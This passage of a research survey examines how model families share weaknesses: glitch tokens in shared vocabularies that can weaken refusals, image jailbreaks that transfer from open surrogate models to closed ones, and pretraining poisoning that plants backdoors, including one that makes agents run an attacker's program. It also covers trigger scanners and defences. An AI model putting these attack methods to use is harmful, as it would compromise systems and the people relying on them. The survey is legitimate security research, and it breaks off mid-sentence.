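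The published vocabulary alone gives some information about the data behind it. Byte-pair encoding adds frequent combinations first, so an entry's position in the list indicates how common it was. Zhang and colleagues used this to estimate that pages related to one adult-film performer made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. However, the position reflects the sample used to build the vocabulary, which may differ from the data used to train the model.

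Unlike the list, the weights reflect what happened to an entry during training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) applies singular value decomposition to the table that gpt-oss-120b uses to produce tokens, to find groups of entries that the model tends to favour in the same situations. A score based on this method, which can be computed without running the model, picked out a glitch token that users had already reported. Miyashita recommends that developers check their models this way before release. Rediscovering one known token is weak evidence that the check would find new ones, but the check takes little compute.

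### Whether a shared vocabulary means shared faults

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence that the vocabulary matters. They asked OpenAI models to repeat the polluted Chinese phrases exactly. GPT-4 Turbo, with the older vocabulary, repeated all of them because its tokenizer splits them into more ordinary pieces. Nine models with the newer vocabulary each repeated 33% to 60% of them, but at least 89% of normal Chinese entries.

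| Model | Normal entries repeated | Polluted entries repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, older vocabulary | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.0% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 92.9% | 46.0% |

All the newer models had the same kind of weakness, to varying degrees. As in Finke's test, nano did better than mini. These are only success rates, though, and two models that each fail on half the entries could fail on the same entries or on different ones.

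In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared individual vocabulary entries. They asked older models to repeat each entry, spell it and count its characters, and classed it as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks.

| Models with the same vocabulary | Shared glitch tokens | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B | 1,070 | 33.56% |
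| Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B | 955 | 41.76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | 1,827 | 65.04% |

If the overlap is the percentage of glitch tokens found in either model that appear in both, two equally long lists with a 33.56% overlap would have about half their entries in common. Li and colleagues take the higher overlap between Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B as a sign that model size matters. But Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama model, so inherited parameters could also explain it. The two OpenAI models overlapped much more, which shows that a developer's choices can matter a lot even when the models in each pair share a vocabulary.

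The number of glitch tokens also varies within families. Land and Bartolo counted only entries that a model almost always fails to repeat. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used the same three tasks as Li and colleagues, so its counts are far higher than Land and Bartolo's.

| Study | Models | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Llama 2 7B and 70B | 20 | 32 |
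| Land and Bartolo | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 556 | 462 |
| Land and Bartolo | Gemma 2B and 7B | 3,161 | 800 |
| Tang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 22,026 | 15,878 |
| Tang and colleagues | Gemma 4 E4B and 31B | 48,287 | 36,045 |

Many of the errors in the last two rows may be trivial, because language models are often bad at counting characters. In the ten models that Tang and colleagues tested, between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens caused failures only on that task. But the smaller models also failed more often on repetition alone.

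Sibling models with a shared vocabulary have the same entries that could become faults, and their training determines which ones do. Larger models seem to learn more from the few occurrences of a rare entry, though the gpt-oss and Llama 2 results are exceptions. Someone attacking a closed model could use the faults of its open sibling as leads, but would still need to test each one.

### From odd errors to unsafe answers

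Most of the known effects are nuisances. Tang and colleagues found that when an icon library's name was written as one word, a model described a fort-building game instead. It answered correctly when a space divided the name. Such errors could matter if the string is a product name in a database or a function name in a program. Glitch tokens also waste computing power. Li and colleagues found that answers to them averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal tokens.

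Finke's test recorded failed translations and clues about training data, but no failure of GPT-5's safeguards. Other work suggests that glitch tokens can do more harm. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, reports that these tokens can get past safety training and produce unsafe answers. The effect carried over to commercial models, moderation systems and models with other vocabularies, and the researchers reported it to nine developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

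The transfer between vocabularies is surprising because a different tokenizer would usually split the same string into different tokens. A single under-trained vocabulary entry therefore can't fully explain it. Strange text may also distract a model for other reasons. If so, a closed model with its own vocabulary would not be safe from these attacks, and having an open sibling would matter less.

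The *GlitchPatch* experiments tested more directly whether the tokens themselves are responsible. Tang and colleagues put randomly chosen glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three open models, and 23.4% of the answers were unsafe. When they replaced the glitch tokens with other tokens that spell the same text, the rate fell to 6.1%. The text was the same, so the glitch tokens probably weakened the models' refusals. But the researchers did not test the requests without the inserted strings, so it is unclear how much of the 6.1% would have occurred anyway.

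A shared vocabulary also makes possible an attack that requires more access than a chat user has. In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024), an altered small model steered a larger safety-trained one, but the attacker had to control how the larger model generated its text.

### Repairing one model at a time

Tang and colleagues' replacement method works outside the model. For each known glitch token, software searches for a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same text and that the model handles well. It stores the best sequence in a table and substitutes it whenever the glitch token appears. Across ten models, the method repaired 85.1% of glitch tokens and reduced their share of the vocabulary from 14.9% to 2.3%. The software never replaces normal tokens, so they are unaffected.

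Each table fits only one version of one model. A developer must therefore build a separate table for every size in a family, even if all sizes share a vocabulary, and rebuild it after further training. Building a table took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours per model on eight processors, which is little computing time for a large company.

Other repairs change the model's calculations. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) adds small branches that activate when a glitch token appears, and reports an average repair rate of 86.88%. In Tang and colleagues' tests on a different set of models, the same method repaired 70.7%. GlitchEdit, from the *One Bad Token* study, mixes the embedding of a glitch token with those of normal ones. It repaired only 58.4% but cut unsafe answers to 8.8%, a larger reduction than GlitchCleaner achieved, so a method that is better at fixing spelling and repetition is not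 necessarily better at restoring refusals.

Preventing the problem would be simpler. Finke recommends leaving uncommon strings out of the vocabulary, and Land and Bartolo recommend building it from text that resembles the training data. Both have to be done before training, so they can't help a model already in use.

### What OpenAI tested before release

OpenAI tested both gpt-oss models on plain harmful requests and conflicting instructions, as well as known jailbreaks. The models handled the harmful requests about as well as o4-mini but were worse at following the operator's instructions when a user's message contradicted those instructions.

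OpenAI also simulated a well-funded attacker who retrains gpt-oss-120b. It rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests and trained it further on biology and hacking tasks. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" threshold for dangerous capability in either field. OpenAI found that an existing open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests, though not always the same model. The outside reviewers METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations about the retraining study, and OpenAI acted on 11.

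These tests concern what people could do with gpt-oss itself. OpenAI also asked whether retraining could make the model dangerous and whether its release would advance the biological capabilities of open models. Neither question covers what the weights might reveal about GPT-5 or whether they would help someone attack it. OpenAI could easily have done a basic check by searching for glitch tokens in gpt-oss and trying them on its closed models.

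OpenAI can't correct such an oversight by withdrawing the model, because the licence lets anyone copy and modify gpt-oss, and existing copies keep working after OpenAI removes the official download. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot add safeguards to those copies or revoke access to them.

OpenAI can still give its future closed models a new vocabulary, which would make much of what people learned from gpt-oss less useful against them. Land and Bartolo found that some glitch tokens from Claude 2 caused problems in Claude 2.1 but not in Claude 3, which apparently has a different vocabulary. A new vocabulary would not undo what people have already learned from the gpt-oss weights about GPT-5's training data.

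## Open models as stand-ins for closed ones in attacks with images

An attack hidden in an image does not pass through the tokenizer, so the vocabulary that links gpt-oss to GPT-5 plays no part in it. To prepare such an attack on a closed model, an attacker needs an open model that responds to images similarly. An open model from the same developer is an obvious candidate, but experimental results are mixed on how much a shared developer helps. Images optimised to make one model answer harmful requests have mostly failed on other models, even those with the same image encoder, but images that only change what a model appears to see have worked on recent closed models from several developers.

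### How a language model reads a picture

In a vision-language model, a projector converts the image encoder's output into the same form as token embeddings, so that the language model can process it together with the text. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes this setup in LLaVA, an open model that joins the CLIP encoder to the chatbot Vicuna. LLaVA's developers first train only the projector, on pictures with matching text, and then train the projector and the language model together. Two teams that start with the same encoder and language model can therefore end up with different projectors.

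An attacker has far more freedom with a picture than with text. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) compare the number of possible inputs in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible forms. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible pictures has almost 1.9 million digits. Unlike GCG's search over tokens, a search over pictures can also follow the gradient directly and adjust every colour value slightly.

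This freedom makes it easy to break a given model, but the resulting picture may be less likely to work on others. Many pictures can break the first model, so the search is not especially likely to find one that exploits a weakness other models share.

### Forty models and almost no transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 open models. Most came from Prismatic, a research suite that combines various encoders, language models and training datasets. The researchers optimised each image to make a model answer many harmful requests, then showed the same image to the other models. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the answers were.

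Every image jailbroke its source model, typically after fewer than 500 optimization steps, whether or not the language model had safety training. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. They also did not transfer between models that differed mainly in size, such as the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 joined to CLIP.

Optimising an image on eight models at once didn't help it transfer to others. In three such experiments, the image broke all eight models but none outside the group, and the search took about as many steps as it did for a single model. If the search had needed to find a weakness shared by all eight, it should have been harder. It seems more likely that one image can contain eight separate attacks.

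Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they required each image to work for all requests. But strong safety training can't explain their result, since training a language model to read pictures often accidentally weakens its refusals.

### Models that were nearly identical

The researchers did find some transfer when they made the models much more alike. The models shared an encoder, a language model and the projector's random starting values, and differed in one detail of their training. The scores below are approximate and run from 0 to 100%.

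| Model shown the image | Score before attack | Score with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | | 87.5% |
| Same start, additional training data | 15% | 40–60% |
| Source model after three times as much training | 30% | 40% |
| Same start, but projector first trained alone | | no transfer |

Images optimised on eight of these near-copies at once raised the score on a ninth almost to the maximum. But again, none of the images worked on the model whose projector had first been trained alone.

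A closed model would therefore have to be very close to an open one for this attack to work, perhaps a later checkpoint of the same model. Different sizes in a family are seldom that close. The sizes of Ministral 3, for instance, share an image encoder but have different projectors, and that difference may be enough to stop an image jailbreak from transferring. An attack on the encoder itself could still affect every size.

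### Open and closed models from the same developer

Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, had more success with closed targets. They studied an attacker who sends a harmful request to several models and needs only one to answer it. For each of four open models, they trained a generator that slightly alters a picture to suit a given request, then tried the altered pictures on a closed model. In three of the four pairs, both models came from the same developer.

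The researchers trained each generator separately in the first version of the attack. In the second, they trained the generators together so that each specialised in the requests it handled best.

| Open model | Closed target | Success, trained separately | Success, trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen-VL-Max | 43.6% | 51.2% |
| GLM-4V-9B | GLM-4V-Plus | 52.1% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.9% | 46.1% |
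| MiniGPT-4 13B | GPT-4o | 47.7% | 55.2% |
| All four | At least one of the four | 69.5% | 86.8% |

Xiang and colleagues also tested random pairs of open and closed models and report that their chosen pairs did better. They give no success rates for the random pairs, so the size of the advantage is unknown. A common developer doesn't seem to be essential. MiniGPT-4 doesn't come from OpenAI, but it was about as good a stand-in for GPT-4o as the other open models were for their developers' closed ones. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) describes MiniGPT-4 as a frozen image encoder joined to Vicuna by a single linear layer.

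It is also unclear how much the altered pictures contributed. In a separate test on requests from the same collection, the generator for Qwen2-VL-7B broke that model only 38.5% of the time, less than the 43.6% it achieved on Qwen-VL-Max. Something besides the alterations may have contributed to the higher rate. Perhaps Qwen-VL-Max would have answered some of the requests with any picture attached, but the researchers don't report how often it answers them without an attack.

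*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) does include this control. GPT-5 gave answers that counted as harmful to 24% of requests without any attack, and to 26% with images optimised on Qwen2-VL-7B. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 30% to 20%. The paper suggests that the surrogate was too small compared with these models, but they are also unrelated to Qwen. The closed models in the matched pairs, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, and their developers have released several generations since.

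The closed models tended to resist the same requests. If the four separately trained attacks had succeeded independently, at least one would have worked on 1 − 0.564 × 0.479 × 0.611 × 0.523 = 91% of requests, well above the actual combined rate of 69.5%. Some requests are apparently hard to get past any of these models, regardless of developer.

Xiang and colleagues also made separate pictures to attack two siblings, the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.6. The 7B failed on 36.5% of requests, the 13B on 15.3%, and at least one of them on 40.4%. Both therefore failed on 36.5 + 15.3 − 40.4 = 11.4%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.34. The same calculation gives 0.13, 0.33 and 0.43 when Qwen2-VL-7B is paired with each of three models from other families. The siblings were not unusually likely to fail on the same requests, but one pair is too few to support a general conclusion.

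Closed siblings can also differ unexpectedly in how well attacks transfer to them. *VERA-V* (2025) found that attacks combining pictures and text transferred better to GPT-4o than to the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and suggests that the smaller model refuses more strictly.

### A proof with two equivalent networks

Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, two of the researchers behind the negative result, later contributed to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. The paper distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representation, and uses this distinction to explain why text jailbreaks transfer and image jailbreaks mostly don't. It adds that attacks on the representation can transfer if the two models' representations line up.

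The simplest proof uses a network that turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x) and computes its output as a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network arranges the same information differently. Its internal numbers are Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel out:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The outputs are always equal, so any attack on the input transfers perfectly.

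Now suppose the attacker adds a list of numbers δ directly to the internal representation. The first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), which are generally different.

Suppose the first network represents an input as (2, 1) and has weights (1, 0), so its output is 2. If Q is a quarter turn, the second network represents the same input as (1, −2) and has weights (0, −1), so its output is also 2. An attack that adds (−3, 0) to the first network's representation changes its output to −1. Adding the same numbers to the second network's representation gives (−2, −2), but its output stays at 2 because its weight on the first number is 0.

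An accidental match becomes very unlikely with longer representations. If Q is a random rotation and each representation has H numbers, the strongest attack on the first network has, on average, an effect about √(2/(πH)) times as large on the second. Half the time, it pushes the second network's output in the opposite direction. For H = 4,096, a typical size for a 7B language model, the effect is about 1.2% as large.

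### How well the explanation fits

The paper applies this to pictures by treating the language model as the network under attack. Text is the model's input, while a picture passes through a projector and is inserted directly into the model's representation as numbers. Each vision-language model has its own projector, so the same picture becomes differently arranged numbers in each model.

This fits the Prismatic results well. Sharing an encoder and a language model isn't enough for attacks to transfer if the projectors differ. Models that start from the same projector and train on slightly different data should stay partly aligned with each other, but training the projector alone first would make it diverge.

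Further experiments also point to the projector as the obstacle to transfer. No two models represented pictures similarly just after it, but models with the same language model did so again in the final layer. When the researchers optimised the projector's output instead of the picture, the attacks transferred. This isn't a practical attack on a closed model, because an outsider can't insert numbers at that point. Text attacks made on two Prismatic models also transferred to others, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the target. They seemed to work better on models with the same language model.

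However, the proof doesn't establish that a picture counts as an attack on the representation. A picture is an input to the whole model, and two models that answered identically for every picture would fail on the same ones. The Prismatic models evidently react differently to altered pictures, and the proof doesn't explain why. In the paper's own experiment, pictures altered to fool simple image classifiers worked almost as well on classifiers trained from other random starting points. Transfer may depend less on where an attack enters than on whether the models still react alike to the unusual inputs that the search finds.

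The results for the matched open and closed models are harder to explain. About half of the attacks succeeded, although there is no obvious reason why MiniGPT-4 and GPT-4o should have similar internal representations. The images may have carried a readable message. The attack used to train the generators starts from a scene that suits the request, so part of its effect may come from content that any capable model can recognise. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, one image had to serve for every request, so its content could help less.

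### Changing what a model sees

In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) slightly altered one picture so that open encoders would represent it like a second picture, then checked whether closed models shown the altered picture described the second one. They used only three CLIP encoders and did not query the closed models while optimising the pictures.

The attack succeeded 77.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1, and averaged 77.1% across ten commercial models. Two earlier methods, which compared only the encoders' final layers, averaged 36.2% and 44.0% with the same encoders. Nie and colleagues used several late layers and favoured changes that worked consistently across encoders. Making the target models reason for longer did not reliably protect them.

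These results are compatible with the input-based explanation if capable encoders all learn roughly the same relation between pictures and their meaning. Changing what a picture appears to show would then affect all of them, regardless of how each model passes the encoder's output to its language model. A jailbreak must also make the language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

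A model that misreads an image can still cause harm. Nie and colleagues also got unsafe images past content moderation, and an agent that misreads a screen could take the wrong action. An attacker who wants to cause such misreadings has little need for a small model from the target's developer, because public encoders already work so well. Keeping the small model private would probably do little to prevent these attacks.

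### When the defence is the common flaw

Developers can harden image models by training them on altered images or by first passing images through a purifier, a filter that tries to remove the alterations. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that systems hardened in similar ways can share their remaining weaknesses. They used a simple gradient attack with small alterations and counted how often it caused a wrong answer.

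| Hardened systems attacked | Attack made without the defence | Attack made on a similarly hardened system |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers trained on doctored pictures | 0.4% (one pair) | 1.4–13.6% |
| LLaVA with encoders trained on doctored pictures | 0–0.6% | 6.0–11.8% |
| Classifier behind one of eight purifiers | 5.0–32.8% | 58.0–96.2% |

The purifiers had the most serious problem. They reduced the success rate of an ordinary attack to 16.5% on average, but an attack optimised through a single surrogate purifier succeeded 79.5% of the time. The eight purifiers included simple blurring filters, image compression and image-generating models, so very different techniques had similar weaknesses.

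All the purifiers protected the same classifier, and the attacker had full access to it. That alone doesn't explain the result, because attacks optimised through a simple blurring filter succeeded only 7.4% to 13.2% of the time against four of the stronger purifiers. But an attacker who didn't know the classifier behind a closed system would probably succeed less than 79.5% of the time.

Success rates of 1.4% to 13.6% for the hardened classifiers look low partly because these models also resist direct attacks. Transferred attacks were between a tenth and a third as successful as direct attacks on the target. Similar architecture did not explain the transfer, since attacks developed on an ordinary classifier almost never worked on a hardened one with the same architecture, and attacks in the other direction succeeded only 5.6% of the time.

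The hardened encoders shared more of their weaknesses. Two of them, FARE and SimCLIP, failed on 11.6% to 11.8% of pictures optimised on the other, and on 12.8% to 13.8% of pictures optimised on themselves. Malik and colleagues explain that both methods retrain CLIP while keeping its output close to the original. This common origin may contribute to the overlap, but it can't explain it alone, since pictures optimised on the original CLIP had no effect on either encoder. The test also kept the same projector and language model throughout, which removed what seems to have stopped transfer between the Prismatic models.

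Hardening still helped. A direct attack on LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder succeeded 35.0% of the time, about three times as often as the best transferred attack on a hardened version. A developer who hardens every model in a family the same way makes each one safer, but shouldn't count on one to resist attacks when another fails. Wang and colleagues recommend designing defences so that their remaining weaknesses differ, and testing whether an attack that works on one also works on the others.

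## The same 250 poisoned documents in models of four sizes

In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the training data, whereas doctored pictures and attack strings target a model that already exists. The planted documents can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If a family's models share a training corpus, every size could acquire the same backdoor.

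In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack to work at all four model sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

### Seventy-two models

The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly into the training data for each combination and trained each setup three times, for 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

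Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training. A backdoor that switches off refusals can be measured only after safety training has taught the model to refuse.

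They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is low when each token is easy to predict from the text before it. If the n tokens of a passage have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

A model with a perplexity of 50 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

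The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the training text this was. The two middle rows were calculated at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | about 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | about 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | about 140 billion | 0.0003% |
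| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For the 13B model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of this length.

### Why more clean text did not dilute the poison

The 13B model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did little to weaken the poison's effect. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. That can't be the whole explanation, because halving or doubling the clean text for a model of fixed size also made little difference. A likely reason is that the trigger almost never occurs in clean text, so adding more gives a model few chances to learn that something else should follow the trigger.

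The researchers also tested a backdoor that made the 6.9B model from the Pythia research family switch from English to German. They resumed the model's training from a checkpoint saved halfway through and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had been trained on.

However, 250 poisoned documents are not always enough. The researchers found that the number required rises when each batch contains more of them. When they fed Pythia batches made up entirely of poisoned documents, a high success rate took four batches, or about 4,100 documents. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

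Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present, and increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how much poison they needed. If b is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the dataset, they could approximate the success rate with

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86ᵇ)

By this formula, reaching an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas might fit their data equally well.

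### How far clean training weakened the backdoor

After poisoning Pythia, the researchers trained it for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Fine-tuning Llama on 100,000 clean examples removed its backdoor almost completely.

They also simulated safety training by fine-tuning Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers, which reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. This result is only partly reassuring, because the examples corrected exactly the behaviour the researchers had planted, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples to correct it.

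The main experiment showed that a fixed number of poisoned documents can plant a fairly harmless behaviour in models of up to 13B parameters, before any realistic post-training. It was still unclear whether a dangerous behaviour would survive in a finished product. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises earlier work in which attacks that caused gibberish, false beliefs and prompt stealing survived post-training, but a jailbreak backdoor mostly didn't. That work poisoned 0.1% of the data, about 600 times the share in the 13B model.

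### Larger models and complete training

Two later projects each planted the same backdoors in several sizes of a model family. *Gaperon* (2025) describes an open French-English family trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Its developers gave every size two harmless triggers that switch the model's language. They used 25,600 documents for each trigger and data from the UK AI Security Institute.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a dangerous behaviour, a backdoor that made an agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained three sizes of the Qwen3 architecture from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer, using clean post-training that included imitation of good answers, preference training for safety and reinforcement learning. One kind of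 trigger was a rare string that an attacker must place in the agent's input, and the other was text that could occur naturally on the victim's machine.

| Backdoor | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaperon, switch to French | 1.5B, 91.2% | 8B, 98.9% | 24B, 99.3% |
| Gaperon, switch to German | 1.5B, 89.6% | 8B, 98.3% | 24B, 99.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, natural trigger | 0.6B, 13.1% | 1.7B, 51.9% | 4B, 92.7% |
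| Hu and colleagues, rare trigger | 0.6B, 2.1% | 1.7B, 4.0% | 4B, 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. Models trained without the poison never ran it, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

Gaperon extends the evidence to a 24B model and to far more clean text, but with about a hundred times as many poisoned documents as Souly and colleagues needed. The agent experiment by Hu and colleagues gives stronger reason to doubt that 250 documents would be enough for a serious attack. When they reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, 1/200 of the amount in their main runs, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts in the single 4B model they tested. A behaviour that has to survive post-training may need many more documents, even if the number doesn't grow with model size.

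Larger models may not always be worse affected. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data poisoned with text that favoured one company over a rival. With 0.1% poison, the models' preference for that company rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. After instruction tuning, 7.4 points of that increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

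The difference may come from the trigger. Post-training can easily weaken a preference that affects ordinary answers, but it rarely changes a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular string. The models in Graf and colleagues' experiment were also smaller and had less post-training. For general damage to a model's predictions, rather than planted behaviours, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that sensitivity to poison increased with size.

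### A common cause

If a developer trains a whole model family on a contaminated corpus, the sizes can all fail on the same trigger. In jailbreak transfer, an attack developed on one model works on another because the two happen to share a weakness, whereas here the attacker creates the weakness in every size. Training each size from its own random parameters wouldn't prevent this, since Souly and colleagues did so and the poisoning still worked.

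Because the shared cause is the training corpus, the problem could affect models from more than one developer. Graf and colleagues report that pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up 97% of the documents in the training collection Dolma 3 and all of the documents in two other well-known collections, DCLM and FineWeb. Two unrelated model families could therefore pick up the same backdoor, and a customer who uses both for diversity would gain little protection against it.

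Most poisoned pages would never reach a model, though. Graf and colleagues simulated an attacker who posts comments on web pages, and found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters, so about 0.13% of attempts would succeed (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055). At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, which the researchers consider feasible with automation.

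They suggest that developers strip comments from pages, or compare snapshots of a page over time and treat newly added text with suspicion. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims. The poison in Hu and colleagues' most successful attack was also ordinary prose, so a filter for strange text would probably miss it.

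### Looking for the trigger in a small sibling

An open model from a poisoned family could reveal the trigger for closed models in the same family. This is an inference from how backdoors behave, not an experimental result. Whoever planted the documents already knows the trigger but could use the open model to check privately whether the poisoning worked. Someone else could search the open model for the trigger and then try it on a closed one. A defender could do the same before release, and might save a lot of computing by searching the smallest model.

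There are several ways to search a model for a hidden trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and can reproduce them when suitably prompted. Their scanner collects this text and tests repeated fragments for signs of a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

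The scanner depends on the model leaking what it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test in which only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and tried a simpler method. They inserted each of about 24,000 candidate strings into some 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. This identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, whereas gradient searches such as GCG found only general jailbreaks. But the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates, and a defender can't count on having it on their list. The method also takes about 3.6 million model runs, so it makes sense to start with a small model.

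*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find triggers from a model's weights without running the model. In tests on two small models, the method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. All three of these studies used backdoors inserted by fine-tuning, so the methods may work less well on poison from pre-training.

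Searching the small model saves compute only if it learned the backdoor strongly enough. For Gaperon, the trigger works about 90% of the time on the 1.5B model, and each test should take roughly a sixteenth of the compute of one on the 24B. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the small model loses this advantage. A defender who tried the correct natural trigger 32 times on one prompt would have a 92.7% chance of exposing the 4B model, but only a 13.1% chance of exposing the 0.6B model. Reaching about 93% on the 0.6B model would take 19 prompts, since 1 − (1 − 0.131)¹⁹ ≈ 0.93. If the compute for a run is proportional to the number of parameters, testing the small model would take nearly three times as much compute.

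A clean result on the smallest model is therefore weak evidence that the largest is safe. Results also vary by chance, because each size is a separate training run. With the rare trigger, one of Hu and colleagues' three 4B models failed on 20.0% of prompts, about twice the average.

Once a defender has found a trigger, they can also use the small model to study it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language-switching backdoors in models with 1B and 8B parameters and suppressed them by disabling particular features of the models' internal activity. Those features may be in different places in models of different sizes, so a developer would have to find them again in each model.

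The trigger may not transfer exactly from the small model to the large one. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often work, but different models respond to different fragments. A defender who has recovered only an approximate trigger from the small model should try variations of it on the large model before concluding that it is clean.

Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which doesn't require knowing a backdoor's trigger. A developer can use the same check for every model size it hosts. The check would stop an agent from running a suspicious program, but it wouldn't catch a backdoor that only changes what a model writes.

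## Mixed pools of models before and after training on one teacher

Training several models on the same teacher's outputs could accidentally give them the same flaw, as an attacker does deliberately by poisoning a shared corpus. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested this by counting how many different attacks it took to break every model in a pool, before and after training all the models on outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and then Claude Opus. It took fewer attacks after training, though some of that drop may only be because individual models became easier to break.

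### Counting the attacks a pool can withstand

The measure starts from a pool of M models and one harmful request. Let k be the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of the pool, where a model counts as broken if it fails on at least one of them. Then

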